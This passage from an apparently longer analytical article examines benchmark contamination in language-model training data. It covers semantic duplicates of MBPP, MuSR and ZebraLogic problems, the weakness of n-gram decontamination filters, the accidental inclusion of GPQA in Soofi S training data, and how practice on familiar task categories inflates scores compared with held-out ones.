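MBPP consists of short Python problems for beginners, such as computing the volume of a sphere. Training on exact duplicates of half the problems raised scores by 16.6 points on that half and by only 2.4 on the unseen half, which looks like memorisation. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores less on the seen half, by 8.7 points, but more on the unseen half, by 7.2. With about 210 problems in each half, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain on the unseen half could be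 partly chance.

Training on the semantic duplicates also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This gain does not fit the definition of shallow generalization. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that their duplicates were varied enough to require some real generalization. Opus 4.5 had written five rewordings of each problem and several differently structured solutions, with a comment above every line of code. Training on a stronger model's annotated code may simply have made Olmo 3 better at programming.

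As with ZebraLogic, the model had already been trained on similar material. The corpus search found at least one semantic duplicate of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data, so the starting score of 46.4% already includes any gain from those duplicates. The experiment therefore measures the effect of additional training on similar problems, which may be smaller than the effect of a first exposure.

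*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) also attributes the score gains from exact copies to memorisation rather than generalisation. In its experiments, models with up to 344 million parameters scored higher the more copies of the MATH test set their pre-training data contained.

MuSR may have turned out differently from MBPP because its mysteries all come from one program and are so alike that a method that solves one is likely to solve the next. MBPP problems share a format but need different algorithms, so memorising one solution helps little with another.

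### A more realistic number of duplicates

A training set made up entirely of benchmark duplicates is an extreme case. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated how common semantic duplicates are in ordinary training data. For each MBPP problem, they took the 0.1% of training texts with the most similar embeddings and checked a sample of 100. On average, 40 were semantic duplicates, which gives a rate of

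$$0.40 \times 0.001 = 0.0004,$$

or 4 per 10,000 training examples for each benchmark item. They then built a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. The other 125 mysteries were the unseen half. For comparison, they trained the same models on 10,000 clean examples and on a set containing exact copies.

This rate is realistic for MBPP, whose simple exercises appear all over the web, but not for MuSR, which had no duplicates in the corpus. Spiesberger and colleagues regard it as a lower bound because they probably missed some duplicates. However, in their appendix they mention only tens to about a hundred duplicates per MBPP problem among some 350 million texts. If that were a full count, the rate would be more than a thousand times lower. The count may include only the matches they checked, but the estimate is rough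 either way.

They ran the test on three base models, which had been through pre-training only, and scored each mystery 20 times. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 49.8% and 55.5%, close to guessing. The table gives their accuracy in per cent after five and ten passes through the data:

| Model | Passes | Seen half, clean data | Seen half, with duplicates | Unseen half, clean data | Unseen half, with duplicates |
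|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 57.4 | 56.5 |
| | 10 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 51.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| | 10 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 59.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5 | 55.4 | 70.4 | 56.4 | 69.0 |
| | 10 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 63.3 | 74.7 |

After ten passes, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the models trained on clean data, and 13 to 17 points higher on the seen half. Clean data alone also raised most scores, so this comparison is more informative than one with the untrained models. It rules out the possibility that any fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

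The Olmo 3 result is less convincing than the other two. After five passes, duplicates had made no difference to Olmo 3's score on the unseen half. By ten passes, the model with duplicates had improved by 5.9 points, but the clean model had lost 6.4, so more than half of the final gap comes from the clean model getting worse. The model with duplicates scored only 5 points higher after ten passes than the clean model had after five. Neither Qwen model declined in this way on clean data.

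The gains also took a lot of repetition. With ten passes and four duplicates, each mystery in the seen half appeared 40 times in some form. Only Qwen3.5 had a large advantage after five passes. The difference on the unseen half after ten passes is statistically significant for all three models, but the significance test compares answers to the same questions, so it cannot measure how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the training. The first version of the paper reported no gain on the unseen half for Qwen3, so differences in training matter.

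Ten passes over exact copies raised Olmo 3's score on the seen half to 75.5% but left the unseen half at 51.2%, about the same as with clean data. But Qwen3.5 scored 100% on the seen half and 75.0% on the unseen half, so it memorised the answers and also learned something it could apply to new mysteries.

### What the models may be learning

A model might learn a procedure that works throughout a benchmark. Each MuSR logic tree has branches for means, motive and opportunity, and another for facts that merely look suspicious. A model that learns to check both suspects against this list can do so for every mystery in the set. The checklist may help little on TrueDetective, whose puzzles do not come from MuSR's program. This would explain equal gains on both halves of MuSR and none on the control.

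Olmo 3 might also be learning from the way the teacher model reasons. Opus 4.5 solves 91.6% of the MuSR mysteries, and Olmo 3 solved 85.8% to 87.1% after training on Opus 4.5's worked solutions. After training on solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%, Olmo 3 solved 81.3% to 82.5%. The choice of teacher therefore affects the result, but even the weaker teacher's solutions raised Olmo 3's score by at least 15 points.

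These runs do not separate the effects of the teacher's style from those of its method, since a better teacher both writes differently and makes fewer mistakes. Researchers could separate them by training Olmo 3 on Opus 4.5's solutions to unrelated problems and measuring how much of the gain remains.

Training on texts about a similar subject is not enough to raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on non-duplicate texts from its own training data whose embeddings were close to the benchmark's. Scores on MuSR and MBPP stayed within 2.6 points of where they started. The MuSR test is weak because the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and were not murder mysteries of the same kind.

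For ZebraLogic, the closest matches in the corpus, apart from duplicates, were mostly easy zebra puzzles and Einstein riddles, which belong to the same task category as the test. Training on similar text lowered the score from 36.9% to 22.9%, so sharing a task category evidently does not guarantee a gain. Easy puzzles with short solutions may have taught the model to stop reasoning too early, although the experiment did not test this. If the similar texts kept their original answers, these runs also lacked Opus 4.5's worked solutions, and that lack may explain part of the difference from the runs with duplicates.

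Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, provide evidence on whether shared wording or a shared task matters more. They trained two Qwen models to choose from a numbered list of options, imitating a commercial model called Jev. One of their tests was Banking77, in which the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. The training data had no messages from Banking77, but every training mixture included similar sorting tasks from other fields, such as online shopping.

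Accuracy on Banking77 rose by 4.9 to 7.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 69.0%, and by 37 to 42 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, from 22.2%. Li and Wagle had removed training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with any test, so a standard text filter did not prevent these gains. The larger model gained 5.6 points in the first 100 training steps of one mixture and only 2.1 more when training ran for nearly 3,000, so it seems to have learned something simple quickly.

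Li and Wagle measured shared vocabulary by comparing the content words in each training mixture with those in each test, giving rare words more weight. A mixture with reasoning problems was closer in wording to MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, than a mixture made up mostly of sorting tasks and common-sense questions was. But training on the reasoning mixture barely changed the larger model's MMLU score, which went from 77.1% to 76.9%.

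The results on JevBench, a varied set of 231 decision problems, support the same conclusion. Training on the sorting mixture, which was closer to JevBench in wording, lowered the larger model's score from 81.4% to 74.9%. Training on the reasoning mixture, which was less similar in wording but closer in its range of question types, left the score at 81.4%. Li and Wagle conclude that shared task formats explain the gains better than shared vocabulary.

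Li and Wagle use "format" to mean more than layout. They put all their training examples into the same template of numbered options, so layout cannot explain why scores improved on Banking77 but not on MMLU. Banking77 and the training data both involved working out what a customer wants, which is closer to a task category. But every training mixture included that task, so Li and Wagle could not measure how the models would have done on Banking77 without it.

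At least on the tasks they tested, LoRA did not confine the model to narrower learning, despite the worry that it might. On one mixture, LoRA and full fine-tuning gave the larger model nearly the same Banking77 score, 75.4% and 75.2%. On the more varied JevBench, LoRA scored higher, with 84.0% against 80.1%.

Training on one kind of task can also teach a model habits that cause errors on another. The sorting mixture contained no yes/no questions, and "none of these" was the right answer in only 250 of its 95,461 examples. After a full pass through this mixture, the larger model answered "yes" to 49 of the 74 yes/no questions in JevBench, up from 36, although "yes" was correct for only 35. It also gave less probability to options such as "none of these", and misleading keywords led it to wrong answers more often.

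## What do the filters fail to remove?

Semantic duplicates can remain in training data after decontamination, and they can raise scores on some benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data, which the Olmo team had already filtered, and found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks.

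### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of text, including a 1% sample of the pre-training data and everything used in the later stages. For each test problem, they used embeddings to select 100 matches from each of five training datasets, either the closest 100 or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, judged whether each text posed the same task as the test problem or a broader task that includes it. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked the flagged pairs.

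The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge flagged at least 96% of the pairs in which the two tasks were the same. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training task was broader than the test task. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because they searched only 1% of the pre-training data and because the judge missed more duplicates than it falsely reported. They also stopped at 100 matches per dataset and would probably have found more duplicates if they had looked further. Using only the closest match, they found duplicates for 28.4% of CodeForces problems.

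False alarms weaken this argument a little, because a problem counts as duplicated if even one of its matches does. Suppose an MBPP problem had no duplicates at all. The first judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs, so after 100 independent checks the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.955^{100} \approx 0.99.$$

This objection doesn't undermine the MBPP result, because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, far more than false alarms could produce. The CodeForces figure is less certain. The judge made no mistakes on the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, but that is too few to rule out a 1% error rate, which would produce a false alarm for 63% of problems. The second judge must have removed some of these errors, though the researchers give no error rate for the two judges together.

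The count also depends on a broad definition of a duplicate. A language model sorted 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by how the training text related to the test problem:

| Relation of training text to test problem | CodeForces pairs (%) | MBPP pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
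| Same task in another human language | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Complementary task | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| More general task | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

One MBPP pair shows how loose the match can be. The test problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training text asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but the model still has to make that conversion. Someone could reasonably say that the training text teaches a standard algorithm and doesn't duplicate the test problem. Excluding the pairs in the last row leaves 37% of the CodeForces pairs and 57% of the MBPP pairs.

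### How few duplicates the text filters caught

Spiesberger and colleagues then reproduced several developers' filters, added some standard methods, and ran them all on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs each removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's match on 50-character strings | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3's match on 13-grams | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's pipeline | 5.83 | 0.10 |
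| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash, a fast estimate of shared n-grams, with a 13-gram check | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Detection of copied code | not run | 0.21 |
| Similarity of code embeddings | not run | 0.20 |
| All of these together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

These figures probably understate what the filters would catch in raw data, because the Olmo team had already filtered out many of the easiest matches. No text filter could be expected to catch two different problems that share an algorithm. But the filters also missed some nearly word-for-word restatements, which made up 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs. All the filters together removed only 10.9% of the pairs.

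Exact copies also survived. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained copies of at least 70% of the ZebraLogic puzzles with grids of four by four or larger. The true share may be higher, because the researchers checked only the ten closest training texts for each puzzle. Any n-gram matcher can find a verbatim puzzle when run on the right dataset with the right benchmark in its index. These copies therefore point to a gap in what the developers checked, which a better matching method would not have closed.

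All these tests evaluate filters that compare wording or code, so they do not measure how many duplicates an identity filter would miss. The pairs the search found do show some ways an identity filter could fail.

### Missing and mismatched keys

An identity filter needs a task label for every training example, and most web text has none. The MBPP duplicates include a C function for the volume of a sphere, a Java program that reverses the vowels in a word, and a note in Chinese about sorting a dictionary by its values, all of them unlabelled. A developer who keeps all unlabelled text will keep these duplicates too, but deleting it all would leave hardly any pre-training data. A language model could assign the missing labels, but the filter could then wrongly keep or remove texts that the model mislabelled.

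Even when tasks have keys, the same task may appear under two different ones. In one CodeForces problem, the task is to count the pairs of positions $i < j$ in a permutation $p$ of the numbers from 1 to $n$ such that $p_i \cdot p_j$ is divisible by $i \cdot j$. A problem in the training data has the same task, but with an array belonging to someone called Chef. The two problems have different stories and allow different inputs, and a filter that takes its keys from titles or contest numbers would not match them.

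Filters that match names can also miss contaminated tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) examines Tabula-8B, a language model trained to predict one column of a table from the others. One of its tests uses 753 survey records to predict whether a woman has a paid job. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on this test, and Gorla and Puduppully found all 753 records in its training data, with the answers. Some columns had different names in the two places. The number of older children was "kids618" in the test and "k618" in training, and other household income was "nwifeinc" in the test and "inc" in training. A filter that identified tables by their exact column names would therefore have left the whole test set in the training data.

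A training task can also contain a test task as a special case. CodeForces often publishes an easy and a hard version of the same problem. In one test problem, the solver cuts triangular pieces from a polygon-shaped cake, using only corners already chosen by someone else. In the hard version, which was in Olmo 3's training data, the solver may choose up to $y$ more corners. A program for the hard version also solves the easy one when $y = 0$. A filter that matches individual problems would leave the hard version in the training data, but one that matches contests would remove both versions if the rewritten training copy still had its contest number.

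Most composite tasks do not come from a numbered series. One possible repair is to give each example a set of keys $G(x)$, one for every task it contains, and to keep only the examples that share no key with the benchmark:

$$D' = \{\, x \in D : G(x) \cap K = \varnothing \,\}$$

A filter that compares the components of tasks would remove a program that reads two lists and prints their common elements if the benchmark includes finding common elements. But someone has to list the components of every training task, and a large program has hundreds. A more complete list also makes the filter delete more training data.

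Keys can also be lost when developers make new data from old. If a model rewrites benchmark questions and the developers save the results as a new dataset, the dataset's name no longer shows where the questions came from. The SWE-smith tasks described earlier came from other repositories, but their style was based on a benchmark example. To preserve the link, each new example has to carry the keys of everything used to make it, including the examples in the prompt.

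### When only the answers are in the training data

One of Tabula-8B's tests uses data that seem to have been absent from its training, although the answers were present. Tabula-8B is Llama 3 8B, a general language model, further trained on T4, a collection of about 4 million tables from the web and GitHub. In the test, the model has to predict the day of the week of a workout recorded by Peloton, an exercise company, and the columns it can use include the date. Tabula-8B was right 99.4% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common day would be right about 21% of the time.

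Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for the workouts' identifiers, times and instructors, and found no matching records. When they searched for one of the test dates, 30 November 2021, together with the word "Tuesday", they found 844 records in unrelated tables, including a log of transit delays in Toronto. A model that has memorized such records can answer the question without working anything out. A filter keyed to the dataset, its source or the subject of exercise would not remove the transit log.

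The search does not prove that Tabula-8B answered from memory, because it covered a single date and the model may have learned to calculate weekdays. Testing the model on dates two centuries from now, which few tables pair with a weekday, would help distinguish recall from calculation. The absence of Peloton records is also less certain than the presence of the weekdays. T4 fills about 150 archives containing millions of files, and Gorla and Puduppully looked only for particular patterns. They acknowledge that such a search can show contamination but can't rule it out.

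The Peloton score is good evidence that Tabula-8B can fill in a missing weekday, but very weak evidence that it has learned to reason about tables in general, which was the reason for testing it.

Another part of the study shows that a filter keyed to the dataset can leave in training examples that raise test scores. In some of the tests, the model has to say which quarter of the distribution a number, such as a share's closing price, falls in. For comparison with Tabula-8B, Gorla and Puduppully trained the same base model on 50,000 general instructions and no tables. On 26 datasets with this kind of question, it beat always choosing the most common answer by 5.6 percentage points. When they added 10,000 training examples of the same kind of question from 20 other datasets, the margin rose to 25.8 points, compared with 34.0 for Tabula-8B. A filter keyed to the dataset would have kept all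 10,000 examples, because none came from a dataset used in the tests.

Gorla and Puduppully attribute the improvement mainly to familiarity with the answer format. But the gain was uneven. With the practice examples, the model's margin was 48.2 points on the 12 financial datasets and 6.7 on the other 14. Tables of share prices closely resemble one another, and many include an "adjusted close" column that is nearly identical to the closing price the model has to predict. The researchers picked the 20 practice datasets at random, so some probably contained share prices too. If so, the model could have learned to use that column from one company's prices and then done the same with another's. A key for the category "share prices" would have removed that practice, but a key for each company's dataset would not.

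### GPQA in the training data of Soofi S

In July 2026, the developers of Soofi S, an open model for German and English, disclosed that they had trained it on reworded test questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These included questions from its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to a dataset called QA-base. The developers had meant it to contain German and English paraphrases of questions that the makers of 25 benchmarks had set aside for training.

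GPQA has no training questions. Its makers published the whole test as a single file, and Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels such a file "train" by default. The developers' program selected data by this label, so it selected the entire test. Paraphrased questions entered the training data in English and in machine-translated German. When the developers checked the rest of QA-base, they found that three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, had entered the same way.

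Droste and colleagues saw nothing unusual while training Soofi S. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the second training phase, which included QA-base. Over the same phase, its score on a set of science and mathematics questions rose by 9.0 points and its HumanEval score by 18.3. The developers say they never treated such curves as a defence against contamination. They did not train a second model without the GPQA questions, so nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from them. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the first version of the results put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, on GPQA Diamond. The developers have since withdrawn their GPQA results.

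A provenance key, a label for the benchmark each question came from, could have caught the error. The developers tested Soofi S on GPQA, so the key "GPQA" would have appeared in both the training data and the evaluation set. A key that combined the benchmark's name with the misleading label "train" would also have worked, because the evaluation must have used the same file, as there was no other, and "GPQA, train" would have appeared in both. The mistake was to trust what the label seemed to mean instead of comparing it with the labels of the test data.

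But the filter would have worked only if the key had survived the rewording and translation. If the developers had recorded only that a question came from "QA-base", the filter would have found no match. A filter against the developers' own evaluation set would also have kept the other three benchmarks, because they did not test Soofi S on them. Droste and colleagues disclosed all four because anyone who later tested the model on those three could have mistaken an inflated score for ability.

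Filtering by the benchmark's name alone would also have removed the genuine training questions of every benchmark that the developers used as a test, and those questions were the purpose of QA-base. To keep them, a filter needs a correct label that distinguishes a benchmark's training questions from its test questions.

The developers now check each dataset against a list of permitted parts, compiled from the dataset's original publication. They also search the final training data for n-grams from all their tests. The list addresses the cause of the error. The search is a weaker safeguard because the questions had been paraphrased, and n-gram matching can miss paraphrases. In this case, the open release of QA-base helped more than either check, because outsiders found the GPQA questions by reading the data. People involved in the project told The Decoder that this supported the case for publishing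 training data.

### Deleting too much

A developer could respond to all these misses by choosing broader keys, but broad keys also delete useful data. To stop a model from recalling that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday, for example, the developer would have to remove every table that pairs dates with weekdays. The model could then no longer answer the Peloton test from recall, but it would also know less about the calendar.

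MBPP has the same problem on a larger scale. Its duplicates in Olmo 3's data include requests to pick the even numbers out of a list, add up nested lists and find the elements two lists share. Programmers write such code every day, and a model that had never seen any would be a poor programming assistant. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP also improved Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, so deleting them might well reduce programming ability beyond the benchmark. As with the deletions for DROP, a lower MBPP score afterwards would be hard to interpret.

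Filters that compare meaning can delete too much as well. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a small model to recognise duplicates of MBPP problems and tried it on 560 pairs, a quarter of which their judges had labelled as duplicates. It found 125 of the 140 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 420 pairs. In ordinary training data, duplicates are much rarer. At their estimate of 4 per 10,000 examples for each test problem, the same error rates would give

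$$4 \times \frac{125}{140} \approx 3.6 \text{ duplicates} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 9{,}996 \times \frac{3}{420} \approx 71 \text{ other examples.}$$

The developer would delete about 20 harmless examples for every duplicate. The ratio would be lower in practice, because most training examples look nothing like an MBPP problem and are easier to reject than the close matches in this test. Shortlisting the likely matches with an embedding search would lower it further.

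Deleting the affected test problems instead would leave the training data intact, but it is hardly practical for these benchmarks. MBPP would have no problems left, and CodeForces would keep about 113 of its 468. Those remaining would be harder than average because the easier problems were more likely to have duplicates.

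## How large is the gap between familiar and held-out task categories?

Broad identity filters delete useful data, so a developer needs to know roughly how much practice on a task category adds to a score. Researchers can measure this by training a model on some categories, holding others out, and testing it on new items from both groups. Because no test item appears in the training data, copying can't explain a larger gain on the trained categories.

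Suppose training adds 30 points on trained categories and 6 points on held-out ones. A benchmark split evenly between the two groups reports a gain of 18 points. If a share $s$ of the benchmark comes from trained categories, the reported gain is

$$G = \Delta_{\text{held-out}} + s\,(\Delta_{\text{seen}} - \Delta_{\text{held-out}})$$

With half the benchmark drawn from trained categories, the overall gain is 6 + 0.5 × 24 = 18 points, so 12 of the 18 points depend on the benchmark's choice of categories. On an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, the expected gain is 6 points, a third of the overall figure. If 90% of the benchmark came from trained categories, the same model's overall gain would be 27.6 points.

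The 24-point difference estimates the category-specific part of the gain only if the trained and held-out categories are about equally difficult and have similar room to improve. Suppose the trained categories rose from 40% to 70% and the held-out ones from 90% to 96%. The held-out score could have risen by at most 10 points, and the model eliminated 60% of its errors there, compared with half on the trained categories. The 24-point gap would then be a poor measure of the effect of category overlap. Held-out categories that are far too hard cause a similar problem, because their scores stay near zero even if the model's reasoning improves.

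### Three degrees of familiarity

The method is older than today's reasoning models. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Google researchers fine-tuned a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions and called the result FLAN. They grouped the tasks into clusters, such as reading comprehension and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). To test each cluster, they trained a separate copy of the model on all the others.

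*OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that FLAN's average accuracy was 62.3% on 15 test sets from held-out clusters, compared with 52.5% for the model it started from. This 9.8-point gain covers only held-out categories, so it can't by itself measure the gap between familiar and held-out ones.

Iyer and colleagues, at Meta, set out to measure both sides. They combined eight collections into 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories, counting each dataset as a task, and fine-tuned Meta's OPT models on most of them. Their tests had three levels of familiarity:

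| Test material | Closest material in training |
|---|---|
| New items of a seen task | Other items from the same dataset |
| A new task in a seen category | Other datasets in the same category |
| A task in an unseen category | Datasets in other categories |

To keep the levels separate, they searched for 13-grams shared between training and test datasets. They manually inspected about 14,000 pairs in which more than 1% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

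The 15 test sets from the FLAN comparison cover the second and third levels. On four question-answering sets, whose categories were in the training data, the largest OPT-IML model scored 29.8 points higher than the original OPT. On the other eleven, which test inference and the meaning of pronouns, it gained 23.5 points, although their categories were new to it. The 6.3-point gap might seem to measure category overlap, but FLAN's results on the same sets suggest otherwise:

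| | Four question-answering sets | Eleven other sets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-IML: was the category in training? | Yes | No | |
| OPT-IML: average gain in points | 29.8 | 23.5 | 6.3 |
| FLAN: was the cluster in training? | No | No | |
| FLAN: average gain in points | 14.4 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

FLAN shows the same gap even though its training always excluded the task cluster being tested. The question-answering sets may be easier to improve with any instruction training.

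A strange result on CB, an inference test with three possible answers, affects these averages. OPT scored 8.9%, far below chance, and OPT-IML scored 75.4%. Without CB, the gap is 10.6 points for OPT-IML and 7.7 for FLAN, which leaves about 3 points that category overlap might explain. FLAN is an imperfect control because it started from a different model. It also treated reading comprehension and other question answering as separate clusters, so when the researchers held out one, the other stayed in the training data.

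The first level, new items of a seen task, produced a much larger gain. OPT-IML trained on some items from Spider, a dataset of database-query writing tasks. On new Spider items, its score rose from 34.0 to 85.3 on Rouge-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. On DART, a held-out task of turning data into sentences, the score rose from 22.5 to 44.1. On MultiWoZ, a held-out task of tracking what a customer wants in a conversation, it fell from 12.1 to 3.6.

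Some of these gains came from learning what an answer should look like. When the prompt included five worked examples, which show the format, the gain on DART shrank from 21.6 points to 1.1, and the gain on Spider shrank from 51.3 to 33.5. The three datasets are too few, and their starting scores too different, to give a reliable average for the gap.

A better comparison keeps the test the same and changes the training data. Iyer and colleagues did this with a smaller OPT model by adding training datasets whose answers include written-out reasoning. The average Rouge-L score on two held-out datasets of that kind rose from 12.2 to 31.6. Differences in difficulty can't explain the rise, because the test questions were the same. But Rouge-L compares the whole answer with a reference that contains an explanation, so a model could score higher by learning to write explanations even if its conclusions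 were no better.

They also trained models on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, always including the seen test tasks. Training on more tasks improved scores on new tasks and new categories but left scores on seen tasks unchanged.

### Gains from puzzle generators

Since 2025, several groups have published large suites of puzzle generators for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These suites make it easy to hold out categories, but few published results compare trained and held-out categories under comparable conditions.

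Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, provide more than 100 generators in domains such as algebra, logic and games. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on several tasks from one domain, then tested it on another task from that domain. Scores rose in all five domains they tried:

| Domain | Gain on a held-out task in the same domain (points) |
|---|---|
| Algebra | 11.7 |
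| Algorithms | 7.4 |
| Arithmetic | 6.3 |
| Games | 3.3 |
| Cognition | 2.0 |

The average gain is 6.1 points. Each test had only 50 problems, so the 2-point gain in cognition amounts to one more correct answer per run.

In a second experiment, the model was trained on one domain and tested on others. Scores rose in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the average change across all 16 was a gain of 9.7 points. Training on algorithm puzzles raised the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%, while training on algebra or games lowered the score on ARC-style puzzles by about 2 points.

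The two experiments used different test sets, so these averages don't show that practice in a different domain helps more than practice in the same one. Before training, the model scored 89.7% on the first experiment's arithmetic test and 29.6% on the second's, so it had far more room to improve in the second.

Neither experiment gives the gain on the trained tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues plot the training reward, which counts both correct answers and correct formatting, but their held-out scores count only correct answers, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The reward rose sharply at the start, partly because the model learned the answer format, and some of the transfer between domains may have the same cause.

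The gain also depends on the base model. After training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles, the Qwen model scored 9.7 points higher on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A Llama model of similar size gained 1.1 points from the same kinds of puzzles.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SynLogic*, do report scores on fresh items from trained categories. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 33,000 puzzles of 35 kinds, including ciphers, sudoku and zebra puzzles, and tested it on ten new puzzles of each kind. The table also includes three reasoning benchmarks (KOR-Bench, BBH and BBEH) and three maths tests, with accuracy in per cent:

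| Test | Base model | Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | After SynLogic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles of the 35 trained kinds | 1.6 | 12.0 | 52.9 |
| KOR-Bench | 10.9 | 54.7 | 62.2 |
| BBH | 58.4 | 84.5 | 85.8 |
| BBEH | 3.3 | 17.5 | 25.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| MATH 500 | 68.6 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

The SynLogic model scored 51.3 points higher than the base model on the trained kinds of puzzle and an average of 13.7 points higher on the maths tests. Its lead over Qwen's instruction-tuned version, which never trained on SynLogic, is 40.9 points on the puzzles and 3.1 on maths, with similar scores on two of the three maths tests. The gap between puzzles and maths is about 38 points in both comparisons, but most of the apparent transfer to maths disappears in the second.

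This gap is probably larger than the one between trained and held-out puzzles would be. Maths questions differ from logic puzzles in more than category, and MATH 500 started at 68.6%, so its score could not have risen by 51 points. The three reasoning benchmarks can't serve as held-out categories, because Liu and colleagues took many of their 35 puzzle types from those benchmarks.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the puzzles. They trained one copy of the base model on maths and programming, and another on maths, programming and SynLogic puzzles, for the same number of steps. Adding the puzzles raised scores by 10.1 points on BBEH and 6.4 on KOR-Bench, both of which share task categories with SynLogic. It raised scores by 1.2 points on a programming test, 1.3 on AIME and 2.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

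The average gain was about 8 points on the benchmarks with category overlap and 1.6 on the others. Both copies had trained on maths and programming, so only GPQA Diamond tests a subject outside both training mixtures. The copy with puzzles spent less of its training on maths and programming, so any gain on the maths and programming benchmarks suggests some transfer. But gains of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance, since Liu and colleagues trained each mixture only once.

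Chen, He and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on puzzles from 36 generators in *Enigmata*. Their model beat OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini on new puzzles from the suite and on ARC-AGI, where it scored 32.8%. Neither result measures performance on held-out categories, because the new puzzles came from the same suite as the training puzzles, and the project page, ByteDance Seed's *Enigmata*, lists ARC-AGI puzzles in both stages of training. The page also lists AIME maths problems in the second stage.

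In a separate, more relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues added Enigmata puzzles to the training of a much larger model, Seed1.5-Thinking. The model's scores rose on several maths tests and on GPQA Diamond. The science questions in GPQA Diamond are a different task category from puzzles, so that gain is evidence of some transfer.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built a suite of 400 generators, held out 50 whole generators at random for testing, and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the rest. The smallest training set contained only multiplication. The next added division, sorting and a game based on Euclid's algorithm.

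For all four models, accuracy on 2,500 problems from the reserved generators improved as the training set included more generators. The training setup was otherwise the same, and even one generator can supply unlimited problems, so the improvement came from the variety of generators. This agrees with what Iyer and colleagues found for language tasks.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone, then tested it on new problems of the trained kind and on the reserved generators. The other suites lack this comparison. However, Zeng and colleagues plot the results as curves without printing the scores, and training on one category at a time gives little idea of the average gap.

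The largest runs used all 400 generators and tested on six outside benchmarks of maths, programming and logic. A model that had stopped improving on its original training data gained an average of 3.37 points. Continued training on the original data added only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing power. Training on puzzles can therefore improve performance on other tasks, but the gain is much smaller than the 40 or 50 points SynLogic training added on its own kinds of puzzle.

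### Why new puzzles still give practice

Developers of puzzle generators often point out that their programs never need to repeat a puzzle. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BEYONDBENCH*, generate new problems for every evaluation and put the number of possible instances at more than 10<sup>15</sup> for each of 44 tasks. If all instances are equally likely, the chance that a million training puzzles include a particular test puzzle is at most

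$$\frac{10^6}{10^{15}} = 10^{-9},$$

or one in a billion. For two tasks, placing queens on a chessboard and solving Boolean formulas, they give a lower figure of more than 10<sup>12</sup>. Even then the chance would be only one in a million.

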